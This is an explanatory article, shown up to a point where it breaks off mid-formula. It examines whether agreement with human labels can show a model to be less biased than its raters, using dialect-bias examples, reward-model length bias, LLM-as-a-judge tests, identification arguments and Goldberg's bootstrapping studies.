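# Can a model be shown to be less biased than the people who labelled its training data?

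## What does it mean for a model to be less biased than its raters?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples, and for many tasks people supply the answers. These people are called raters or annotators, and developers use their judgments as labels to train or test a model. Raters decide, for example, whether a comment is offensive, which of two chatbot answers is better, or which applicant should get an interview. The trained model then makes the same kind of judgment about cases no rater has seen. Raters make mistakes, and some of these are systematic, such as judging speakers of one dialect more harshly or favouring longer answers. Anyone thinking of replacing the raters with the model will want to know whether it is less biased than they are. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms can counteract cognitive biases because they take no mental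 shortcuts, but that they can also perpetuate discrimination if it has shaped what they learn to predict.

Labels enter a model in two common ways. A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Its developers collect a few labels per item, usually keep the majority label, and adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to those labels. A reward model gives a single score to each output of another model, such as a chatbot. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and training finds scores that fit their choices, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time. The formula does not distinguish good reasons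 for a preference from bad ones, so a bias that many raters share passes into the scores, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues.

Developers then test the model on new labels from similar people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for a language model that stands in for human raters. Several people rate each item, evaluators combine the ratings into one "gold" label, and the model's score is how often it agrees with that label. If the labels used to score a model, called its reference labels, contain the same errors as the model, its score will be too high. In *False Confidence* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, the same predictions scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from a model with similar faults.

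### Bias and noise

The target for an item is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can observe it. Bias is error that goes in the same direction over many items, while noise is error that varies without pattern between raters or occasions and averages out. A single mistake can't show whether it comes from bias or noise. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a program that must decide who "she" is in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse. If it wrongly picks the nurse, that looks like a gender stereotype, but the program may make the opposite mistake just as often.

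Suppose a rater marks four essays out of ten, and her marks miss the targets by +1, +3, +2 and +2 points. Her average error is +2, which is her bias. Around that average her errors scatter by −1, +1, 0 and 0, a variance of 0.5. The mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.5, and this equals 2² + 0.5. The general identity is

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The identity holds because each error can be written as b + d, where b is the average error and d is the remainder. The square is b² + 2bd + d², and the middle term averages to zero because d does. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that the identity is "completely trivial" but extremely important, since it makes noise as much a source of error as bias.

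Being less biased is different from being more accurate. A model that gave every essay 2 points too many would have a mean squared error of 4, so it would be more accurate than the rater but exactly as biased. A model with errors of +4, −4, +4 and −4 would have no bias but a mean squared error of 16.

Averaging several raters reduces only the variance term. If n raters all have bias b and each adds independent noise with variance v, their average has a mean squared error of b² + v/n. With the numbers above, that is 4.5 for one rater, 4.05 for ten and 4.005 for a hundred. The remaining 4 comes from shared bias, meaning bias common to all or most raters.

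Biases that differ from rater to rater can partly cancel out, and the same error may be called bias or noise. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in its review of *Noise*, Kahneman's book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, counts a single judge's leniency as a bias. But if one judge is lenient and the next is severe, the court system as a whole has noise, and a panel of both would cancel much of it. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split a label's error into parts due to the item, the rater (strict or permissive, expert or not) and the moment (fatigue, distraction). In a large panel, the momentary lapses average out and the raters' habits shrink to the panel's average habit, but errors that the item leads everyone to make remain.

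An organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers. In Kahneman's "noise audit", several people who do the same job judge the same case, and the organisation measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%. No such audit exists for shared bias, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

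### An example with two dialects

A hypothetical dataset has 500 comments in dialect A and 500 in dialect B. In each dialect, 100 comments are truly offensive and 400 are not. All raters misread the same 100 inoffensive comments in dialect B as offensive, perhaps because they do not know how its speakers use certain words. Each rater also flips 10% of labels at random through careless mistakes.

In dialect A, the average rater flags 90 of the 100 offensive comments and, by slips, 40 of the 400 inoffensive ones. In dialect B, the rater again flags 90 of the offensive comments. Raters read 300 of the inoffensive comments correctly but flag 30 of them by slips. They misread the other 100 and flag 90 of them, leaving 10 unflagged because a slip undoes the misreading.

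| Average rater | Dialect A | Dialect B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Inoffensive comments flagged | 40 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 160 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 74% | 82% |

The false positive rate is the share of inoffensive comments that get a flag.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It matched the crowd's labels 91.4% of the time. But among the tweets that the crowd had not labelled offensive, it called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. These rates treat the crowd's labels as correct, so they don't include the crowd's own misreadings.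 A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), cites a second 2019 study that found the same disparity in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" covers several faults, and a measure of one can miss the others entirely.

General harshness or leniency is the gap between how often a judge says yes and how often yes is correct. The average rater in the example flags 34% of comments when 20% are offensive. Part of that excess comes from noise. In dialect A, where nobody misreads anything, raters still flag 26%, because there are four times as many inoffensive comments to mislabel by chance as offensive ones. For yes-or-no labels, it therefore helps to track both the share of actual positives a rater catches (sensitivity) and the share of actual negatives the rater passes (specificity). *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked both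 for seven labellers whose agreement with expert labels ran from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Some leaned towards yes, some leaned towards no, and others had low rates for both.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) defines unequal error across groups as a difference in averages: give each kind of mistake a weight, average the weights within each group and subtract. The raters' gap between the dialects is 20 points if only false flags count, 16 if every error counts equally, and zero if only missed offensive comments count. In the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, the choice of weights reverses the direction of the gap. Their classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), although its false positive rate there was five times as high. Presumably the crowd had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that "offensive" usually matched the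 label.

Gaps of this kind also take a lot of data to establish. By Ethayarajh's deliberately cautious formula, it takes 11,903 examples to establish a 5-point gap with 95% confidence, and the largest dataset then available for the gender bias he was considering had 3,160. A 20-point gap takes a little over 760, so the 800 inoffensive comments in the example would be just enough.

Sensitivity to irrelevant features is a third fault, and length is the standard example. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality. Measuring it requires varying length while keeping quality fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, where padding an answer does not make it wrong. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose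 correct one (477 words). They then checked whether a reward model picked the correct answer over the wrong one equally often when it was concise and when it was verbose. An older reward model favoured the verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised them. Because a bias can change sign in this way, "less biased" has to mean closer to zero, not just less favourable to verbose answers.

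Reducing one bias can make another worse. A model that stopped flagging inoffensive comments in dialect A, and otherwise copied the average rater, would be less harsh overall (flagging 30% of comments instead of 34%), but the gap in false positive rates between dialects would widen from 20 points to 30. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a chatbot for long answers. Its answers became shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another.

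### Less biased than whom, and on what?

The claim must specify the human standard the model is compared with, as well as the bias. One candidate is the average rater. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) formally defines this standard as the mean of each individual's accuracy against a correct answer nobody sees. Another candidate is the majority vote of a panel. In the dialect example, the majority vote of a large panel removes the random slips but keeps the misreadings, so it is 90% accurate, with false positive rates of 0% in dialect A and 25% in dialect B. It is more accurate than the average rater, but its gap between the dialects is larger, 25 points instead of 20, because individual raters' slips add false flags in A and correct a tenth of the misreadings in B. A model with a gap of 22 points would therefore be less biased than the majority vote but more biased than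 the average rater.

Comparing the model with the best rater is the most demanding test, at least where raters differ in skill. The raters in the example are equally skilled, and the top scorer among twenty would reach about 84% by luck.

Published studies set the human standard in different ways, so a model could easily beat one standard and fall short of another. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports how well-known language tests calculated their human scores. Most of the ten tasks in the SuperGLUE collection used a majority vote, one averaged individuals, and a separate reading test, SQuAD1.1, scored one arbitrary worker against the others. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, uses the best attempt by any of its experts on each task, so possibly no single expert meets the overall standard.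 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

The comparison also depends on which items are tested. If 90% of the comments were in dialect A, the average rater's accuracy would rise from 82% to 88.4% without anyone judging better. Declerck and colleagues found that on most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test that the systems answered, in one case 3%. Measured bias can also depend on the mix of topics. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward models' scores for matched texts in standard American English and African American English, and found that every model favoured one dialect on some topics and the other dialect on others. A model that is unfair on every topic could therefore have an average bias near zero.

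### When the target is itself a value judgment

The dialect example assumes we know which comments are offensive. In real moderation nobody can look this up, and some apparent rater error may be a different view of what counts as offensive. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, which would not happen if it were pure noise. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 73% of the pairs of raters who labelled a borderline post differently had highlighted largely the same words as their evidence. The raters in these pairs seem to have noticed the same thing but judged it by different standards.

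Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to label data. Raters apply one written policy in prescriptive labelling and give their own view in descriptive labelling. The researchers had groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Raters who gave their own view agreed 73.9% of the time, and raters with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Raters given only a definition of hate speech agreed no more often than those who gave their own view (72.5%).

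If there is a labelling policy, the target is whatever the policy implies for the comment. "Less biased" then means "more faithful to this policy", which someone who thinks the policy is unfair has no reason to value. Without a policy, the natural target is the spread of opinion in a stated population. If 60% of that population finds a comment offensive, the correct answer is 60%, and a biased model misreports the split, for instance by underweighting one group. Much of the disagreement among raters that looked like noise becomes part of the target. The choice of population can therefore change the correct answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury of raters altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

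Whether errors seem to come from the items or from the people labelling them can depend on how the correct label is defined. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 reasoning items that four people had labelled and then reviewed two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied mainly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 between people). When they counted only labels that the same person later rejected, error rates varied mainly between people (1.19, against 0.05 between items).

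Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they make a value judgment when they assume that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they say that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. Calling the 100 comments in dialect B "misread" involves the same kind of judgment, because it depends on what "offensive" means. If it means offensive to people who know the dialect, the raters share a bias and a model could have less of it. If it means offensive to most people in the rater pool, the majority is right by definition, and no model can be less biased than the majority vote.

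## Why can agreement with the raters not settle the question?

Suppose evaluators in the dialect example score two models against the majority vote of a large panel. The vote is wrong only about the 100 inoffensive comments in dialect B that every rater misreads as offensive. One model, the imitator, has learned to reproduce the vote exactly. The other, the accurate model, flags all the offensive comments and no others.

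| | Agreement with majority vote | Agreement with a single rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Accurate model | 90% | 82% | 100% |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order because the accurate model loses a mark for every misreading it avoids. Even so, annotation teams often treat agreement as a stand-in for the truth. Agreement appeals to them, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), because they can calculate it for any task where several people label each item, even if nobody knows the right answers.

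A single agreement score is also a poor guide to accuracy. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that if 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a classifier that scores 90% against them may be 100% accurate or only 80% accurate. In the dialect example, the 80% accurate model would repeat all 100 misreadings and make 100 other mistakes.

For yes-or-no labels the full range is easy to work out. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference label, d the share on which the model disagrees with the label, and x the share where both are true. A model that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so its own error rate is

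(e − x) + (d − x) = e + d − 2x.

Evaluators can observe d and may have some idea of e, but x could be anything from zero up to the smaller of the two. The model makes fewer errors than the labels only if x is more than half of d, meaning it is right in most of its disagreements with them, and counting the disagreements doesn't show how many it got right.

### Moving the error into the target

The problem is not specific to majority votes or to percentages. Write rater j's label for item x as

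g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x),

where f is the target and e_j is the rater's error. Now take any function h, add it to the target and subtract it from every rater's error. The target becomes f + h, the errors become e_j − h, and every label stays the same. The model's outputs stay the same too, so every agreement score and correlation is unchanged. In the dialect example, let h be 1 for the 100 disputed comments and 0 for all others. Those comments are now offensive, and the raters who flagged them were right. More labels from the same raters would fit both versions equally well.

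In statistics, a quantity is identified if enough of the available data would settle it. The raters' shared error is not identified, and this can change what someone ought to do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a "student" model that learns from the labels of weaker "supervisors", which may be people, simple rules or other models. They construct two worlds with identical data, which include the supervisors' judgments but not the correct answers. The student is better than its supervisor in one world and worse in the other.

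Each item in the example has three features, u, z and v, each set to +1 or −1 by an independent coin toss. The first supervisor gives the label 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The target is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. Because the features are independent and their squares equal 1, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the error.

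- In the first world the supervisor's error is 3u/2 + z, which gives 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's error is 3u/2 + z − v, which gives 4.25.
- In the second world the supervisor's error is 5u/2 + z + 2v, which gives 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25. The student's error is 5u/2 + z + v, which gives 8.25.

Li and Cai prove that any rule for choosing between student and supervisor without correct labels is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, so no such rule can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. Adding a second supervisor, with labels −2u + z − v, doesn't help, because the best mixture of the two supervisors for training the student is 5/8 to 3/8 in one world and 3/8 to 5/8 in the other. These results assume squared error and a student whose outputs are a linear function of its training labels, a condition most large models don't meet. The argument about moving h needs neither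 assumption.

Subtracting one rater's label from another's gives g_j − g_k = e_j − e_k, so disagreement between raters shows their errors relative to one another, but not the error they have in common. If three raters give an essay 6, 7 and 8 points, the first is one point stricter than the average and the third one point more lenient. These differences are the same whether the right mark is 4, which makes the strict rater closest, or 10, which makes the lenient rater closest. The unknown common error therefore also affects which raters deserve the most weight, as Li and Cai show for weighted averages of supervisors.

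For yes-or-no labels, very different combinations of true rate and rater error can produce the same flag rate. Raters flag 42% of the comments in dialect B. They would do this if 20% of the comments were offensive and they missed 10% of those and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest (18% + 24%). They would also do this if 40% were offensive and they missed 10% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest (36% + 6%). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that there is a continuum of such combinations for a single annotator.

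Adding more judges doesn't solve this if their errors may be related in any way. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers panels of language models that answer a yes-or-no question, though the mathematics would also apply to people. With no restriction on the errors, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0% to 100%, because every pattern of answers might be equally common among positive and negative items, and the answers would then carry no information. Assuming that positive items draw at least as many yes answers as negative ones is not enough, because the two could still be equal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds a similar limit for models that judge pairs of contradictory claims. If the other claim in each pair were the true one, the models' agreement on the truth would become a shared error,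 but their observed answers would be the same.

### What the difference between model and raters shows

Subtracting the raters' labels from the model's outputs cancels the target f and leaves the difference between their errors: (f + e_model) − (f + e_rater) = e_model − e_rater. This makes some comparisons possible without knowing the right answers. Yu and Xi (2021), in *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions with Machine Learning*, call two sets of decisions on the same items relatively fair if the average difference between them is the same in both groups. If that average differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, one set favours a group relative to the other set. For yes-or-no decisions, the relative bias is one set's gap in flag rates between the groups minus the other set's gap.

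The first world below is the original dialect example. In the second, the 100 disputed comments really are offensive, so the true rates of offensive comments are 20% in dialect A and 40% in dialect B. The raters' only mistakes in this second world are slips. The flag rates are the same in both worlds.

| | Flag rate in A | Flag rate in B | Gap | Bias in first world (true gap 0) | Bias in second world (true gap 20) |
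|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 26% | 42% | 16 | +16 | −4 |
| Imitator | 20% | 40% | 20 | +20 | 0 |
| Model accurate in the first world | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The third model's gap is 16 points smaller than the raters' in both worlds, and this difference is identified. But the model is unbiased in the first world and the most biased of the three in the second. The raters have a bias of −4 in the second world because random slips push both flag rates towards 50%, which shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 16.

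If the model's gap is m and the raters' gap is r, the one whose gap is nearer to the true gap is less biased. The model's gap is nearer if the true gap is on its side of the midpoint, (m + r)/2. For the third model, the midpoint is 8 points, so it is less biased than the average rater if the true gap is below 8. For the imitator, the midpoint is 18, so it is less biased if the true gap is above 18. We don't need to know the true gap exactly, only which side of the midpoint it is on, but we can't learn that from the labels.

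According to Yu and Xi, the findings of Sap and colleagues could come from biased raters or from a real difference between the dialects. They also cite a study in which white basketball referees called more fouls on black players than black referees did. That shows a bias in one group relative to the other, but either group could be closer to the right number of fouls. In another study they cite, black and white judges weighed information about cases and offenders in similar ways, but they would also have done so if they shared a bias.

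A difference of zero is therefore weak evidence of fairness, particularly when the model was trained on the labels it is compared with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses disagreement between a model and its annotations as a sign of bias in the annotations. The method underestimated the bias when the bias was most severe, because the model had learned the corrupted annotations.

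### Scoring against a panel of raters

Relative fairness compares flag rates. Measures such as the false positive rate also need a reference label for each item, and the choice of labels can reverse the result. *False Confidence*, the study of medical images, tested one model for fairness on the same 76 images with two sets of reference labels, one from experts and one from another model. The difference between groups was statistically significant with one set of labels but not with the other.

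Resnick and colleagues show that whether a large enough panel provides good reference labels depends on the target. If the target is the spread of opinion among raters, the best method is to score the model against one rater at a time and average the scores. Majority votes distort the result. If 60% of raters would flag each item, a model that flags everything should score 60%, but its score against the majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

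If each item has one correct answer that nobody can observe, and all mistakes are equally harmful, they find no theoretically justified method. Even a perfect model scores below 100% against any finite panel of noisy raters, because the panel is sometimes wrong. In one of their simulations, the model is right 99% of the time, while raters err on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The model scores 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority vote of five.

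Scoring models against a panel of raters can also rank a worse model above a better one. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, there are three types of item, which 96%, 10% and 54% of raters would flag, and the majority is right about each type. The types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the items. One model is 74% accurate and the other 64%. The more accurate model scores slightly higher against a single rater (61.5% against 61.4%) but slightly lower against the majority vote of three raters (63.1% against 63.3%). The less accurate model does better on the second type, where a single rater is right 90% of the time and a vote of three is right 97% of the time. Much of the more accurate model's advantage is on the third type, where the vote raises accuracy only from 54% to 56%, so that model gains less from the switch to a panel.

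The paper acknowledges that the reversal is tiny. But these examples favour panels, because the raters' errors are independent and most raters are right about every type of item. An infinitely large panel would then give the true scores. It would not if the raters shared a bias. In the dialect example, the accurate model stays 10 points behind the imitator however many raters vote.

The same problem affects rater equivalence, a measure Resnick and colleagues propose for comparing a model with people. It is the smallest number of raters whose combined judgment scores at least as well as the model, with other raters' labels as the reference. In the dialect example, a single rater agrees with another 82% of the time. The perfectly accurate model also agrees with a rater 82% of the time, so its rater equivalence is one. The imitator, which has all the raters' shared bias, reaches 90%. Three raters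 who vote reach about 88% and five reach 89%, but no finite panel reaches 90%, so the measure places the imitator above a panel of any size.

Resnick and colleagues think the unsolved case is rare in practice. They argue that when nobody can observe the truth, the question is usually subjective, and that when it is objective, mistakes on obvious items usually do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. In such cases they recommend scoring against individual raters, as for subjective questions. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help show that a model is less biased than its raters, which requires a target that the raters can all get wrong. A comment that most raters misread also looks like an obvious item. In the dialect example, 90% of raters flag each misread comment, so a score that gives more weight to clear agreement gives full weight to the shared error.

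### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. Researchers set aside one annotator and check, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. They then calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Researchers repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it beats at least half of them.

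The procedure explicitly uses the raters' collective answers as an approximation to the correct labels, which it assumes are unavailable. In the dialect example with a large panel, the imitator does at least as well as the excluded rater on every comment, and the rater does at least as well as the imitator on 90%. For the perfectly accurate model, both shares are 91%, so it passes only because of the cost allowance. If the raters misread 25% of all comments instead of 10%, the shares would be 77.5% for the accurate model and 92.5% for the rater, and the model would fail with an allowance of 10 points.

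*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that also works when different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's label and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. Across 18 language models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompting method for each. In simulations with known answers, the test was better than two earlier ones at accepting models that were less noisy than the human annotators and rejecting noisier ones. These simulations varied how noisy the model was. A model that imitated a bias the annotators share would raise agreement within the panel, so it would pass the test.

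A pass is a good reason to replace a rater with the model when the aim is to reproduce what the pool of raters would have said, but it is no evidence that the model is less biased than they are. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass when tested against the whole pool while departing from the views of a smaller group, and they suggest separate tests for each group. If only a few raters knew dialect B well, a model could still pass while repeating the other raters' misreadings of it.

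Evaluators can use agreement to establish that a model is better than its raters only if they also assume something about how the model's errors relate to the raters'. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that the errors are unrelated, and training the model on the raters' own labels is an obvious reason to doubt that assumption.

### How large would the shared bias have to be?

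Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion that depends on them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this to tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The labels record rearrest, so they miss people who reoffend without being caught.

Let α be the share of a group who reoffended but were not rearrested. The labels count these people as non-reoffenders. Let N be the share of the group who were not rearrested, and F the share who were not rearrested but whom the tool flagged as high risk. The measured false positive rate is then F/N. Counting the hidden reoffenders correctly reduces N to N − α. If the tool flagged all of them, F also falls by α, and if it flagged none, F stays the same. The true false positive rate is therefore between (F − α)/(N − α) and F/(N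 − α). For simplicity, these bounds assume no false arrests.

A small amount of bias in the labels can change whether a model seems biased. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had seemed well calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Using ten score levels, Fogliato and colleagues found that this result would not hold if 20 white defendants at the same level had reoffended without being caught. A second tool, which they built from Pennsylvania data, appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. That finding would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had reoffended without being caught.

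Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness* and applied it to 14 datasets. The most robust measure was demographic parity, which compares how often a model makes a positive prediction in each group. The most fragile were measures of predictive parity, which compare how often its predictions are right. This makes sense, because the rate of positive predictions can be calculated without knowing which labels are correct. But using demographic parity as the standard of fairness means assuming that the true gap is zero, which is false in the second world above.

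The same approach gives a simple bound for the dialect example. Of 500 comments in each dialect, the majority vote flags 100 in dialect A and 200 in dialect B, a gap of 20 points. A model flags 100 in each, a gap of zero, and the majority also flagged all of those comments. Suppose that k of the majority's 200 flags in dialect B are wrong and that its other labels are right. The true rate in dialect B is then (200 − k)/500, and the true gap is 20 − k/5 points. The model is less biased than the majority vote if the true gap is closer to zero than to 20, which happens when k is more than 50, or a quarter of the flags in dialect B. If j of the majority's flags in dialect A are also wrong, the condition becomes k − j > 50, because errors that are equally common in both dialects don't affect the gap.

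Accuracy is harder to settle, because it also depends on which flags are wrong. The model disagrees with the majority on 100 comments, and it is more accurate only if it is right about more than 50 of them. If j is zero and k is at most 50, the model can't be more accurate. If k is more than 150, it must be, because the model can have made at most 100 of the wrong flags too. Between these values, either could be more accurate.

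Evidence that the raters are good at their job can't establish that the model is less biased. Suppose the raters catch at least a share *a* of the positive items, pass at least a share *b* of the negative ones, and flag a share *w* of all items. Chen and colleagues show that the true share of positive items is then between (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*. If raters flag 42% of comments in dialect B, catch at least 90% of the offensive ones and pass at least 70% of the rest, between 17% and 47% of the comments are offensive. That range includes the true share in both worlds. Higher minimum standards would narrow the range, but they could never rule out that the raters make no mistakes, in which case any model with a different gap is more biased than they are. Showing that a model is less biased requires evidence that the raters make at least a certain amount of error, which could come, for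 instance, from checking a sample of their flags against trusted labels.

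## What happens to raters' errors when a model learns from them?

A model that learns from many judgments learns some of the raters' errors but not others. Researchers have measured which errors disappear by studying tasks where they knew the correct answers. Their results give developers some reason to expect a model to do better than its raters. But a model can become more accurate while its bias stays the same or grows.

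### Averaging out noise

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula that imitates an expert can predict better than the expert. He reanalysed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic on an 11-step scale, based on the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality test with 11 scales. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses (psychotic or neurotic). He then calculated how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses.

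| Correlation with diagnosis | Judgments | Formulas fitted to the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Highest of the 29 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| All 29 psychologists' judgments averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologist they imitated. The advantage was small, but it persisted with new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% still did better than their psychologist. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72% did.

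The formulas did better because they are consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same test profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives it the same score. But a formula also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing a telling combination of scores. An equation that Goldberg used separates the two effects:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

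Here r is the correlation between a psychologist's judgments and the diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the psychologist's judgments. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, so it falls if the psychologist gives the scores the wrong weights. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

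The formula that imitates the psychologist has a correlation of G·Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency therefore raised the correlation by 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, and losing the second term lowered it by about 0.05. For the average of all 29 psychologists, the loss was again about 0.05, but consistency added only about 0.04 because averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself.

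Neither step does much to correct wrong weights that the psychologists share. Averaging all 29 raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, and the formula fitted to their average reached 0.33, while the best weighted sum reached 0.46. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that if judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", a formula that imitates them will have the same faults. Correlations also can't detect uniform harshness. If every psychologist had rated every patient one step too psychotic, all the figures in the table would be the same.

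Later studies found the same pattern in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 tasks in which people predicted something from a set of cues (the 2008 journal version has 249). People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the correct answers, and formulas fitted to their judgments would have reached 0.64. The formulas' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent or less expert. It was smaller when people had to find the cues themselves, possibly because they then used information that the formula lacked. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the same judgments the formulas were fitted to, and they caution that only a test on new cases can properly show how well such formulas perform.

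The effect occurs in neural networks as well as in simple formulas. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. The first two both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

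These gains depended on how the researchers turned the network's probabilities into moves. A network that picks each move as often as the players did will also blunder as often as they did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can't do better than the best player in its data, assuming that every player is equally likely to have supplied each training example. A low "temperature" setting makes a network favour its most probable output, so its choice of move becomes in effect a majority vote of the players. This removes blunders that only a few players would make in a given position. When the researchers lowered the temperature of the network trained on players rated up to 1000, its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%.

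A majority vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of move than players rated up to 1000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in this way. They say their results show that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could.

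### More accurate, with a wider gap

In the dialect example, a model that flagged each comment as often as the raters do would be 82% accurate, like the average rater. The imitator always gives the majority's answer, so, like the majority vote, it is more accurate than the average rater (90%) but has a wider gap in false positive rates between the dialects (25 points instead of 20).

How much the gap widens depends on how careless the raters are. Let m be the share of inoffensive comments in a dialect that raters misread, and s the share of labels that they flip by accident. Raters flag a misread comment unless they slip, and flag a correctly read one only if they slip. The false positive rate is therefore

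m(1 − s) + (1 − m)s = s + m(1 − 2s).

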